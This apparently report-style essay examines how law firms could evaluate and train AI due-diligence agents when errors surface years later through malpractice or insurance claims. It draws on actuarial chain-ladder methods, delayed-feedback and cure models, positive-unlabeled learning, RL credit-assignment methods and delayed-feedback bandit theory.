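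The result is about insurers and gives no number of claims, so an insurer that went from no AI-related claims to one would count the same as an insurer that went from five to fifty. EPIC's announcement also doesn't break the claims down by type of error, so it doesn't show whether most involve familiar errors, such as court filings that cite cases an AI system invented. Snape mentions invented citations as a reason courts have punished lawyers, but a court can fine a lawyer without any client making a malpractice claim.

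Snape cites an industry report in which 69% of legal professionals said they used generative AI for work, up from 31% a year earlier. Most of the AI-assisted work that could lead to a claim was therefore quite new when the insurers answered the survey, so most of the errors behind the claims had probably surfaced within a year or two. An invented citation can surface that quickly because the other side's lawyers will look the case up within weeks. The Tolland error would have taken longer. If the agent had reviewed the data room in the spring of 2025, Texas would not even have opened its audit by the time of the survey.

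The survey is good evidence that lawyers' use of AI has started to cost insurers money, but very weak evidence about missed liabilities. Its results would look much the same whether agents were better or worse than junior lawyers at finding unpaid sales tax. One would also expect an increase when twice as many lawyers use the tools, even if each use had become safer.

The rest of the survey suggests that late AI errors would be expensive in transactional work. Sullivan (2026), in *More claims, bigger losses, new tech risks*, reports that only one of 15 claims worth $100 million or more appears to have involved litigation. Insurers told EPIC that transactional losses are large partly because the outcomes are hard to reverse. Undoing the purchase of a company after two years, for example, is harder than withdrawing a false citation from a court filing.

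### What a claim is worth as a training label

A law firm that trained its agent on malpractice claims, giving a low reward to any review that led to one, would have very few claims to learn from. A firm of 400 lawyers would face about three claims a year at ALAS's 2013 rate. About a quarter would come from corporate work, and if 8% of those alleged poor investigation, as in the small-firm data, the firm would see one such claim every 16 years. At 120 acquisitions a year, that is one in about 1,900 deals. The 8% may be much too low for acquisitions, but even at four times that share, the firm would wait four years for each such claim.

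The deals without a claim would do more damage. If the agent missed something serious in 5% of those 1,900 deals, it would make about 95 errors, and the training program would score all but one of them as successes. The Tolland review would be scored as a success for more than two years. If the audit came in year seven, the review would keep that score permanently, because the buyer could no longer sue.

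The one label that did arrive might not concern the reading of documents. In EPIC's survey, 46% of insurers ranked conflicts of interest as the most common or second most common error behind claims, and careful reading does not prevent those. Claims also vary with the economy. Real estate made up about 20% of claims in the ABA's 2007 and 2011 studies but only about 15% in the next study. Fyman's panel attributed the fall mainly to the end of the mortgage crisis. Sullivan suggests that clients who lose money on a deal in uncertain times are more inclined to try to recover it from their lawyers. Two identical reviews could therefore get opposite labels because one company did well and the other did not.

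Using only paid claims would remove some of the noise, though it is unclear how much. Baker and Swedloff infer from the many settlements reached before any lawsuit that the people handling these claims thought the paid ones had reasonable merit, and they note that good studies of medical malpractice reached a similar conclusion. Fyman's panel described insurers paying "nuisance-value" sums to get rid of weak claims. These accounts are compatible if the nuisance payments are mostly small, and a large payment would then be decent evidence that something went wrong. But it would rarely reflect a formal finding that the lawyer made an error. In Missouri, only 12 of the 455 payments followed a court proceeding.

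The label would also attach to the law firm rather than to the person or agent that made the error, because the client sues the firm, which remains responsible for work it gives to an AI system. Missouri sorts claims into 22 kinds of alleged error, none of which indicates whether software read the documents, or which model. Even if a liability had clearly been missed, the firm would still have to work out whether the agent overlooked the document, the associate ignored a warning, or a partner had told both of them to skip that folder.

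Claim files are more useful as cases for people to read than as counts in a training program. The file from a fully argued case could contain the data room, the report and expert opinions on what a competent reviewer should have noticed, which is about as close as real deals come to a verified missed issue. A firm could learn from a few dozen such files, but Levin notes that insurers often treat their information as proprietary, so most firms will have only their own to study.

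## Statistics for outcomes that have not yet arrived

When a law firm scores its agent's past reviews, it is too early to record "no error" for a deal that closed last spring and has brought no claim, because one may still come. Insurers, advertisers and cancer researchers also work with incomplete records, and their methods give a decent estimate of how many claims a group of deals will eventually bring. These methods are much weaker when the agent's mistakes surface faster or slower than those of the people it replaced.

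### Deals with no claim so far

Marsh's *Global transactional risk insurance claims report 2023* (2023) gives the share of insured North American deals on which the buyer had made a claim by the end of 2022:

| Year the policy began | Deals with a claim |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 19% |
| 2019 | 21% |
| 2020 | 14% |
| 2021 | 8% |
| 2022 | 4% |

These figures fall by four-fifths between 2019 and 2022 because problems had less time to surface in the newer policies, so the fall doesn't show that due diligence improved. Marsh says in a footnote that it expects the percentages for 2020 to 2022 to rise. Aon's later count for 2021 is 16.3% of policies, twice Marsh's 8%. The brokers have different clients, but most of the gap is probably due to the extra years.

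Statisticians call such records censored, meaning that the outcome has not appeared by the date of the count but still may. Let *T* be the time from closing to the buyer's notice, with *T* infinite if no notice ever comes, and let *U* be the time from closing to the day of the count. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) records the smaller of *T* and *U* for each case, and whether the event has happened. For Tolland, *T* is 19 months, so a count at month 12 would have the entry "12 months, no notice", which means only that *T* is greater than 12.

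Online shops have a version of this problem. *Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback* (2022) points out that nobody can tell whether a visitor who has not bought anything will buy later or never, so the shop never observes a definite "no".

The standard methods also require that the reason a firm stops tracking a deal is unrelated to the deal's outcome. A firm meets this condition if it counts all its deals on 31 December, but it may not if it stops tracking a deal when the client leaves, since an unexpected tax bill gives a client good reason to leave.

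### Claims incurred but not reported

Insurers have to set money aside for claims that customers have not yet made. Friedland's actuarial textbook, *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques*, gives two meanings for "incurred but not reported". The narrow meaning covers events that have happened but that the insurer has not heard about. The broad meaning adds, among other things, later growth in the cost of known claims. A law firm that wants to count its agent's mistakes needs the narrow meaning.

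The usual method is the chain ladder, which assumes that recent deals will develop as older ones did. Suppose a broker insures 1,000 deals every January and counts the notices in January 2026. The figures in italics are projections:

| Deals closed in January | Notices by month 12 | By month 24 | By month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 98 | 152 | 200 |
| 2024 | 104 | 158 | *208* |
| 2025 | 90 | *138* | *182* |

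Write *C*(*i*, *j*) for the number of notices that the deals of year *i* have brought after *j* years. The growth from one column to the next, which actuaries call the development factor, is

*f*(*j*) = sum of *C*(*i*, *j* + 1) ÷ sum of *C*(*i*, *j*),

where both sums run over the years that have both counts. This is the classical formula that Van Oirbeek (2026), in *The Negative Binomial Chain-Ladder*, takes as a starting point. Here *f*(1) is (152 + 158) ÷ (98 + 104), or 1.535, and *f*(2) is 200 ÷ 152, or 1.316. The deals of 2025 have brought 90 notices, so the estimate of their final total is 90 × 1.535 × 1.316, about 182, and 92 claims are still to come.

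One divided by the combined factor gives the share of claims that have arrived, which in this case is about 49.5% after a year. In Friedland's example for American car insurance, the factor at 12 months is 1.292, so insurers know roughly 77.4% of the eventual cost by then.

The method depends on claims continuing to arrive at the old pace. Friedland warns against using it when an insurer changes how it handles claims or when the law changes, and notes that an insurer entering a new line of business usually borrows a pattern from a comparable one. A law firm with a new agent would have to borrow its pattern from deals that people reviewed. Those deals should also be similar in size to the agent's. A 1987 study by Pinto and Gogol, which Friedland quotes, found that claims take longer to develop when the retention is higher.

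The pace at which notices arrive can change even without a new reviewer. Marsh found that 49% of the notices it received in 2019 to 2021 came within a year of the policy's start, but only 40% of those in 2022. The record number of new deals in 2021 should if anything have pushed the share up. If a group of deals will eventually produce 200 notices and 40% arrive in the first year, a firm that assumes 49% will see 80 notices and predict a total of 163. *A Unified Micro-Model for Loss Reserves, IBNR and Unearned Premium Risk* (2025) tested the effect of reporting delay using an insurer's claims. Doubling the delay raised the unreported share by about 17%, and halving it cut the share by more than 25%. Changing how long claims took to settle made almost no difference.

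If a law firm adopts an AI agent on 1 July, the agent's deals will be three months old on average at the end of the year, and the human-reviewed deals from earlier that year will be nine months old. The agent will seem to cause fewer claims simply because its deals have had less time to produce them, so the firm should group its deals by month of closing.

The firm will also have very little data. Van Oirbeek warns about triangles that cover only five or six years, because the statistical model has almost as many parameters as there are counts. The table above has six actual counts, and Van Oirbeek's model would need six parameters to fit them, which leaves no data for estimating the error. A firm with 80 insured deals a year can expect about seven notices in the first 12 months, and each one adds two to the estimate of the final total.

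### Whether a claim will come, and when

The chain ladder works on totals, but a probability for each deal is more useful for training or evaluating an agent. Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) offers a way to calculate one. Advertisers want to predict who will buy after seeing an advertisement, but a purchase can happen as much as a month later, and they have to update their predictions long before then.

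Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, set out Chapelle's model in full. Applied to acquisitions, it has two unknowns for each deal:

- *p* is the probability that the deal will ever bring a notice.
- *λ* is the rate at which notices arrive, among the deals that will bring one.

Both depend on known features of the deal, such as its size and industry, which form a list of numbers *x*. The model sets *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*b*·*x*)) and *λ* = exp(*c*·*x*), where *b* and *c* are lists of weights, one for each feature. Among deals that will bring a notice, the share that have done so by age *a* is

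*F*(*a*) = 1 − exp(−*λa*).

A deal whose notice came after a delay *d* contributes *p* × *λ* × exp(−*λd*) to the calculation. A deal that is still silent at age *a* contributes

(1 − *p*) + *p* × exp(−*λa*).

The first term is the chance that no notice will ever come, and the second is the chance that one will come later. A computer multiplies the contributions of all the deals together and searches for the weights that make the product as large as possible. This method estimates the probability of a claim and the length of the delay jointly, without having to treat a deal with no notice so far as a success.

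Aon's 49% in the first year corresponds to a *λ* of about 0.67 a year. The formula then gives 74% by month 24, close to Aon's 76%. By month 36 it gives 87%, while Aon's curve is complete because general cover has ended. If one deal in five eventually brings a notice, the chance that a silent deal will still do so is

*p* × exp(−*λa*) ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p* × exp(−*λa*)],

which comes to 11% at month 12 and 6% at month 24. As Chapelle describes it, the model helps decide whether a silent case is old enough to count as a negative example or is too recent to use in training.

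Some of the model's assumptions fit acquisitions badly. Safari and colleagues assume that an outcome cannot be reversed. A tax audit may end without a bill, so the event has to be the notice itself. They also assume that the probability stays constant over time, but a law firm may change its agent every year. Finally, nearly all outcomes have to fall within a fixed window. This was 30 days for the advertising data, but Texas can assess an unregistered seller at any time.

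Later methods do considerably better in advertising. In *TWICE*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on 15.6 million clicks. Perfect knowledge of the final outcomes would improve how well a model ranks buyers above non-buyers, and they measured how much of that gain each method achieved. Chapelle's model achieved 17.5% and their own 81.8%. The possible gain was small, but their method also raised revenue by 1.9% in a live test at Kwai, a video platform.

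Much of the improvement comes from learning the delays separately, from late purchases on old clicks. Li and colleagues start from a simple identity:

early rate = final rate × share of outcomes that have arrived.

A low early count can mean that few outcomes will ever arrive or that they arrive slowly, so the delay has to be estimated from older cases. An advertiser can estimate it from the thousands of late purchases it gets every day. But a law firm's older cases are deals reviewed by people or by an earlier agent, and the new agent may miss different problems, which could take more or less time to surface.

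### The 1,000-deal example

Suppose 200 of 1,000 insured deals will eventually bring a claim. With human reviewers, 49% of the notices arrive in the first year. The firm sees 98 notices by month 12, divides by 0.49 and correctly estimates 200 claims in total.

Now an agent reviews 1,000 similar deals. It is better than the human reviewers at finding problems that surface quickly, such as accounting errors, but worse at finding problems, like Tolland's sales tax, that stay hidden until an outsider turns up. The two differences cancel out, so the agent's deals also bring 200 claims, but only 35% of them arrive in the first year. The firm sees 70 notices, divides by 0.49 as before, and estimates 143 claims, which is 29% too low.

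If the other 130 notices split between the second and third years in the usual proportion, the firm's estimates will develop like this:

| Month of the count | Notices, human reviewers | Estimated total | Notices, agent | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 98 | 200 | 70 | 143 |
| 24 | 152 | 200 | 139 | 183 |
| 36 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

A careful firm could notice the problem in the second year. Its estimate of 143 would lead it to expect about 39 notices between months 12 and 24, but it would receive 69. By then it would have used the agent for two years, partly because of the good result at month 12.

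The drop from 49% to 35% is a severe case. Aon's figures suggest a milder effect if the agent is bad only at tax. Tax accounts for 17% of all notices and 21% of those after the first year, which implies that very roughly 63% of tax notices arrive after the first year. If the agent doubled the number of tax claims and reduced the others enough to keep the total at 200, about 93 notices would arrive in the first year and the firm would estimate a total of 190, an error of only 5%. For a larger error, the agent would have to miss the slow problems in every subject. That could happen if the slow problems are mostly those that no single document reveals, but nobody has published the figures needed to tell.

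The same arithmetic can also make an agent look worse than it is. An agent that is unusually good at finding slow-to-surface problems would miss mostly fast ones. If 60% of its 200 total notices came in the first year, the firm would see 120 and predict a total of 245.

### How many deals a comparison needs

Even with every outcome known, chance makes small differences hard to see. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the claim rates of two groups of deals. The number of deals needed in each group is roughly

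*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The value of *z*₁ is 1.96 if the firm accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists (5% significance). The value of *z*₂ is 0.84 if it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). Suppose the claim rate is 20% with human reviewers and 16% with the agent, which would be a substantial improvement. Then

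*n* = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1344) ÷ 0.0016 ≈ 1,440.

A firm with 80 insured deals a year would need 18 years to fill the agent's group alone. Marsh placed policies on about 1,000 North American deals in 2021, and at that rate a large broker would need nearly three years to fill both groups.

The figure of 1,440 deals per group also assumes that the firm waits for all the claims. If it compares the groups at month 12, when 49% of each group's notices have arrived, the rates are 9.8% and 7.8%, and it needs about 3,280 deals in each group. Undisclosed issues also raise the number. If they account for half of the claims, an agent that prevents a fifth of the rest lowers the overall rate only from 20% to 18%, and each group needs about 6,000 deals.

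Some companies avoid the wait by estimating accuracy from a model's own confidence. If a model gives each of 100 answers a 90% probability of being right, they estimate that 90 are right. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), this works while the stated probabilities match reality, but the estimates typically become too favourable when conditions change. The method would suit due diligence agents poorly. The agent that reviewed Tolland could have been very confident about sales tax, because everything in the tax folder was consistent with its answer.

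### When the agent gets the easier deals

Partners decide which deals to give the agent, and a cautious partner will start with the simple ones. A comparison of claim rates then reflects the partner's choices as well as the agent's skill.

Deal size alone could produce a larger difference in claim rates than the improvement from 20% to 16%. Deals under $100 million make up 34% of the deals Aon insured but 41% of its claims, which Aon attributes partly to their lower retentions. If the overall claim rate is 20%, these figures imply roughly 24% for the small deals and 18% for the rest. An agent that reviewed only the larger deals would seem to prevent a quarter of the claims even if it was only as good as the people reviewing the small ones.

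Location matters even more. In Marsh's figures for 2018 policies, buyers made claims on 19% of North American deals and 9% of those in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. If a firm tried its agent in London first, the region's lower claim rate would make the agent's results look better.

The firm can compare deals of the same size and region, but this splits an already small sample and does not account for unrecorded differences, such as how tidy the seller's books looked. Assigning deals to the agent at random would address both recorded and unrecorded differences. But an associate usually checks the agent's work, so the claims would reflect how well the two perform together.

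The agent's own findings also affect which outcomes appear. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives the example of a lender, which learns whether applicants repay only if it approves their loans. Simple accuracy figures from the approved loans are therefore misleading. Due diligence has a similar problem. The issues an agent reports rarely lead to claims, so a count of claims does not reflect the agent's success in finding them.

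### How long to wait

At some point a firm would like to declare its old deals finished. Cancer researchers have a similar wish, since some patients never relapse and others relapse late. Their cure models use the same formula as Chapelle's for silent cases. The share of patients without a relapse by time *t* is

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *p*) + *p* × *S*ᵤ(*t*),

where *p* is the share who will relapse eventually and *S*ᵤ(*t*) is the share of those who have not done so yet. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues explain that a study can estimate *p* properly only if it continues past the latest time at which a relapse could happen. Otherwise "never" and "not yet" look identical in the data. According to *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026), stopping too early can make the cured share look too large. For a law firm, that would mean too many sound reviews.

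Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a test that divides *S*ᵤ by *S* at the end of the study and requires a result below 5%. With Aon's pattern, a claim rate of 20% and the exponential curve above, the result is 57% at month 12 and 16% at month 36. It would fall below 5% only around month 57, almost two years after general cover ends.

The expiry of the policies can make it look as if no more errors will surface. Researchers look for a flat stretch at the end of the curve as a sign that late relapses are over. In a leukaemia trial that Mudunkotuwa and colleagues examine, the curve was still falling after one year, but by the end, after seven years, it had been flat for more than a year. A curve of insurance notices also goes nearly flat after month 36, but only because general cover has ended.

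### Errors that never surface

Waiting longer makes the estimate of the claim rate more accurate, but the claim rate combines several quantities:

*p* = *r* × *s* + *u*.

Here *r* is the share of reviews that missed an issue, *s* is the share of those misses that ever lead to a claim, and *u* is the share of deals with a claim over an undisclosed issue. The formula ignores deals with both kinds of claim. The firm wants to know *r*. Suppose it has waited long enough to be sure that *p* is 20%, and that *u* is 10%. The claims would be the same whether *r* is 12.5% and four in five misses lead to a claim, or *r* is 50% and one in five do.

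Positive-unlabeled learning is a branch of machine learning for data of this sort. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) gives an example from ecology, where people record where they saw a species, but the species may also be present in places without a sighting. In due diligence, a claim over a missed issue corresponds to a sighting, and deals without a claim are unlabeled. The standard assumption is that the known positives are a random sample of all positives. That is doubtful for missed liabilities, because large debts and debts that state auditors look for are more likely to be discovered.

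*PUe* (2026) drops this assumption and lets the chance of a label depend on the features of the case. It weights each known positive by one divided by that chance. If one in four missed sales tax debts leads to a claim, each claim represents four misses. If only one in fifty missed overtime problems leads to a claim, each claim represents fifty, so one claim more or less changes the estimate a lot.

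The method needs those chances, which counts of claims do not provide. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) studies the harder case where the overall share of positives is also unknown. It proves upper and lower limits on how many examples a learner needs, but more examples help only if every kind of positive has some chance of being labeled. If a kind of error never leads to a claim, the firm has no claim to weight, however many deals it collects, so it has to look for such errors in the documents themselves.

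## Reinforcement learning with delayed reward

When a late outcome arrives, a law firm could use it to train its next agent. It would first have to work out which of the old agent's actions were responsible, a problem researchers call credit assignment. They have made real progress on it since 2018, but nearly all of it concerns step delay, where many actions separate a decision from its reward. Theoretical work on calendar delay, where the reward takes a long time to arrive, describes fairly precisely how much waiting impairs learning but offers few ways to avoid the wait.

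### What one score at the end teaches

Many reinforcement learning programs discount rewards. An action *k* steps before a reward gets credit for the reward multiplied by *γ*ᵏ, where *γ* is a number slightly below 1. With *γ* = 0.99, an action gets credit for 37% of a reward that comes 100 steps later, and about 0.004% of one that comes 1,000 steps later. The agent that reviewed Tolland left the tax folder 3,800 actions before the end. Its credit for that decision would be practically zero, and most of the blame would fall on the last few hundred actions, when it was probably formatting the report.

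Setting *γ* to 1 stops the fading, but then every action gets the same credit. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models, works like this. The model attempts a task several times, and each action in an attempt gets

(score of the attempt − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose an agent reviews a test version of Tolland's data room eight times. The two attempts whose reports name the Texas debt score 1, and the other six score 0. Every action in the two good attempts gets +1.73, and every action in the six bad ones gets −0.58, including those that found a change-of-control clause. These errors in credit average out over enough attempts, because useful actions turn up more often in the good ones. But with 5,000 actions per attempt, this could take a very large number of attempts.

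*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, says an agent's task typically takes 10 to more than 100 turns. If a task that long fails because of one wrong step at turn 3, the dozens of correct steps after it get the same penalty. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), which covers 1,547 papers on long tasks, also found that a single pass or fail gives a training program less information as the task gets longer, and that researchers respond by creating signals for individual steps. Some of these signals are separate rewards for intermediate progress, which a later section covers. The methods below divide up the final score instead.

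### Moving the reward to the right step

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, introduced the idea of redistributing a late reward. The agent first completes many attempts and gets a score for each. A neural network then learns to predict the final score at every step, from what the agent has done so far. Each action's reward is the change in that prediction:

*r*(*t*) = *g*(*t*) − *g*(*t* − 1),

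where *g*(*t*) is the predicted score after step *t*. In the test version of Tolland's data room, a failed attempt might look like this, with invented predictions:

| Action | Predicted score afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the review | 0.40 | |
| Opens the tax folder | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| Writes that sales tax is in order and leaves the folder | 0.10 | −0.35 |
| Opens the sales spreadsheet while checking revenue | 0.15 | +0.05 |
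| Finishes the report without comparing the two | 0.00 | −0.15 |

The largest penalty now falls on the action responsible, 3,800 steps before the end. The four rewards add up to −0.40, and adding the 0.40 predicted at the start gives the final score of zero. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best strategy for the original task remains the best one, because the method redistributes the reward without changing the total. If the predictions are wrong, a correction at the end keeps the total right.

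The gain from RUDDER is faster learning. In temporal-difference learning, an older method, the agent updates its estimate of future reward at each step from its estimate at the next one. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps before the reward arrives. In one of their tests, an agent had to walk to a bomb and defuse it for a reward at the end, while running away earned small immediate rewards. RUDDER learned the task significantly faster than the alternatives at every delay. On 52 Atari video games, it learned faster than the baseline on 32 and more slowly on 20, with the clearest gains on games with long delays, such as Bowling.

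RUDDER needs many completed attempts, though. The Atari agents trained on 200 million frames per game. A law firm with about 14 insurance notices a year could not train the prediction network on real outcomes, but it could train it on test data rooms. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also warn that the network has trouble with very long sequences, and for Atari they cut the games into 500-frame stretches. Later variants simplify the calculation. One listed in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) spreads the score evenly over all the steps, which for Tolland would bring back the original problem.

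### Judging actions in hindsight

A language model already knows a fair amount about which actions lead to which results, so it may not need a separate network to learn this from scratch. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use this knowledge in a method called HCAPO. After a successful attempt, the training program adds the successful result to the model's prompt and measures how probable the model now finds each action that it took. The credit ratio is

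*ρ* = probability of the action, given the success ÷ probability of the action without that knowledge.

A ratio above 1 means the action looks more sensible once the result is known. The denominator is hard to calculate for free text, so Tan and colleagues replace it with the average hindsight probability over the whole attempt. If the model gives "compare sales by state with the permit list" a probability of 0.9 and the average for the attempt is 0.6, the ratio is 1.5. The program multiplies the ratio by the discounted final score, compares the result with the other attempts, and adds it to the ordinary GRPO credit.

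Tan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the success rate rose from 77.6% with GRPO to 91.4%. On WebShop, where the agent must buy a product that fits a description, it rose from 66.1% to 73.8%. The hindsight calculation took only about 8% of the training time. GiGPO, a rival method that compares attempts at points where they reach the same state, did almost as well, with 90.8% and 72.8%. The results therefore support step-level credit over a single score much more strongly than they support hindsight in particular.

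HCAPO is a doubtful fit for due diligence. The program multiplies the ratio by the final score, so every action in an attempt that scores zero gets a hindsight value of zero. The method can therefore show which steps made a review good, but it can't locate the mistake in a bad one, and late outcomes usually concern bad reviews.

Hindsight also undervalues careful searching. Suppose an agent checks nine clean folders and finds the liability in the tenth. The first nine look like wasted effort to someone who knows the answer, but a reviewer who skipped them would have been careless. WebShop agents trained with HCAPO took about 5.8 steps per task, compared with 7.8 under GRPO. Tan and colleagues count this as an improvement, and for shopping it is. In due diligence, an agent that already tends to read selectively could learn to read even less.

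### Explaining an outcome from the log

In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) use a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their experiments, to explain an attempt's outcome from its log. The model identifies the earlier events that contributed to the result and gives each a weight. They call this an explanatory world model. A short program then moves the reward to those events in proportion to their weights. It can repeat the process for each event to move the reward further back, and the total reward always stays the same.

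The method was tested on Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. In one example, the final reward is 4 points: 0.5 for wood, 1.5 for a wooden sword and 2 for stone. The first round of explanation moves the points to those three achievements. The second moves some of those points back to building a table and making a pickaxe, which the player needed to collect the stone.

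In the main experiment, which used a single round, the agent received its whole reward at the end of the game. Corcoll and colleagues limited games to 150, 300, 500 or 1,000 steps and compared three methods. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, stayed close to random play at every length. LaRe, which uses a language model to design the inputs for a learned step reward, did better. The explanatory method scored only slightly higher than LaRe at 150 steps, but about twice as high at 1,000. Its score also rose with game length, while LaRe's did not. Longer games leave more time to earn points, so the gap between the two methods is better evidence than the rise in the explanatory method's score.

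This is the most encouraging result for due diligence, because the advantage grew with the step delay and came from general knowledge. If a model can infer that a pickaxe comes before stone, it can probably also infer that sales in a state without a permit are a warning sign. The method needs information that this knowledge applies to, and in a film recommendation test it did worse when Corcoll and colleagues hid the titles from the explaining model. Data rooms are full of meaningful text, so this weakness may not matter much. A bigger concern is whether a result from 1,000 moves in a game with fixed rules will hold for 5,000 actions in 4,000 documents.

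The method can also assign credit only to events in the log. Tolland's agent failed to compare two documents, and a failure to act leaves no entry. The closest entries are the sentence declaring sales tax in order and the record of the agent later opening the spreadsheet. Penalising the second would be a mistake, since the agent was right to open the spreadsheet.

### When a log cannot show the cause

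A plausible explanation can still be wrong. Zhang proves that a text log sometimes cannot even show whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent chooses between two search methods because of something the log leaves out, such as whether the search tool could read scanned pages that day, and every attempt succeeds. The logs would be the same whether the first method always works and the second would have failed on half of the days, or the reverse.

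The remedy is to restore the exact situation before the action, try the alternative, and compare the scores. For Tolland, that means restarting the agent at action 1,200 with the same files and notes, and making it check where the company sells before it leaves the tax folder. If the agent finds the debt far more often over repeated restarts, leaving the folder was the mistake. Zhang warns that giving the model its old text again does not restore its full state, so researchers should repeat identical restarts to see how much the results vary by chance.

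Chen and colleagues raise the related worry that the signals used to train agents and those used to evaluate them may share assumptions about progress. If the explaining model also treats timely returns in four states as settling the question of sales tax, it will rate the step that caused the loss favorably. A second model of the same kind might then approve the finished report. One protection is to rely on the real outcome at the end of training. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, train an agent partly on its own ratings of its progress but phase these out before training ends. This only works if the real outcome is available during training.

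Zhang sorts the difficulties of credit assignment into six kinds, including hidden information and steps that nobody can check. None of the six covers outcomes that arrive after the model is retired. The methods in the survey take the final score as given.

### The cost of waiting for outcomes

Researchers have a separate theory for calendar delay, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options and gets the result of each choice later. They measure the learner's regret, which is how much worse it does than if it had always picked the single best option. For a law firm, the options could be two agents, and the regret would be the extra issues missed by using the worse one.

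Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, showed that the cost of delay depends on where the outcomes come from. If they come from a fixed distribution, so that each option has the same chance of success throughout, the delay adds a fixed amount:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + sum of (*Δ* × *G*).

The sum runs over the options. *Δ* is how much worse an option is than the best one, and *G* is the largest number of its results that are outstanding at any time. Suppose the firm in the Tolland example handles ten deals a month, each result takes 27 months, and one agent misses a serious issue in 5 more deals per hundred than the other. At most 270 results are outstanding, so the delay adds at most 0.05 × 270, or about 14, missed issues in total, whether the firm goes on for five years or fifty.

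The penalty for delay is additive because the learner doesn't have to wait for the result of a particular deal. Any result for the same agent is equally informative. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 review, reports that the penalty is also mostly additive in problems with several steps.

The other case is an adversary who can choose the outcomes in the worst possible order. Nobody has to be malicious. It is a way of asking what a learner can guarantee if the past may not resemble the future. If a learner's regret without delay is at most *f*(*n*) after *n* decisions, Joulani and colleagues show that with delay it is at most

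(*G* + 1) × *f*(*n* ÷ (*G* + 1)).

The method runs many copies of the learner, each of which makes one decision and waits for its result before making another. The firm would need 271 copies. It handles 1,200 deals in ten years, so each copy would make four or five decisions in that time. Regret in such problems typically grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so the guaranteed limit on regret would be √271, or about 16, times higher than without delay.

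*Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits* (György and Joulani, 2020) later improved on this, with regret of about √(log *K* × (*KT* + *D*)), where *K* is the number of options, *T* the number of decisions and *D* the sum of all the delays. With two agents and a delay of 270 deals, the factor falls from 16 to about 12. The paper cites earlier lower bounds showing that no method can do much better in the worst case. Its learner can also skip decisions with extreme delays, but the guarantee then counts each skipped deal as a possible complete loss.

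Due diligence falls between the two cases. No one changes a company's tax debts to thwart its lawyers, but courts change the law, as in *Wayfair*, and states change what they audit. In a simulation in *Extending Open Bandit Pipeline to Simulate Industry Challenges* (2022), delays averaging about 1,000 decisions made little difference after 10,000 decisions when conditions were stable, but drifting conditions significantly affected the total reward. The firm would need 83 years to make 10,000 decisions, so even the favourable result offers little reassurance. The firm would not need to know in advance which case applied, because *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2022) describes one method that is close to optimal in both.

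### Models that retire before their results arrive

Both guarantees assume the options stay available. If the firm replaces its model every nine months, it will be starting on its fourth model in month 27, when it learns how the first model did on its first deal. The firm may later learn that the first model was better than the second, but it will no longer be using either. The limit of 14 extra misses doesn't help then, because the wait starts again with each new model.

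The firm can learn more from late results if it uses them to compare procedures, because a procedure can outlast several models. For example, it could tell any agent to always compare sales by state with the tax permits. If it applied this rule to a random half of its deals, the results would still be useful in month 27, unless the new model already made the comparison without being told.

The additive result also requires the delay to be unrelated to the outcome, but in due diligence the two are closely linked. A missed issue may lead to a claim in month 19, while a sound review never produces any message. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) shows that when delays are unrelated to outcomes, the learner can rely on the half of the results that arrives first, and the loss from delay depends on the median delay. When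 they are related, that half may be misleading, and the loss depends on the time by which a share of 1 − *Δ*/4 of the results has arrived, where *Δ* is the gap between the best option and the next best.

For claim rates of 20% and 16%, *Δ* is 0.04 and the share is 99%. If a result is whether a claim is made before the insurance expires, the firm reaches 99% only when the six-year tax cover ends. If a result is whether the review missed something, many results never arrive, so the waiting time is infinite and the guarantee is worthless. Lancewicki and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound, so a better algorithm would not help much in the worst case.

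*Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* gives an extreme example of the same problem, in which an option that always succeeds but whose results never arrive looks exactly like one that always fails. Han (2026), in *Regret without Optimal-Arm Feedback under Reward-Dependent Delays*, has since found a method that needs no results from the best option. That suits due diligence, where the best agent should produce the fewest claims. But the method still needs nearly all the results from the worse options, more than 96% of them when the gap is 0.04.

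### Training a new model on old outcomes

Old results can still help train a new model. Learning from actions that a different model took is called off-policy learning, and the standard approach is to weight each result. György and Joulani divide the loss from an action by the learner's probability of choosing it. If the old agent compared sales with permits in 10% of its reviews, each of those reviews counts ten times, to make up for the nine in which it did something else.

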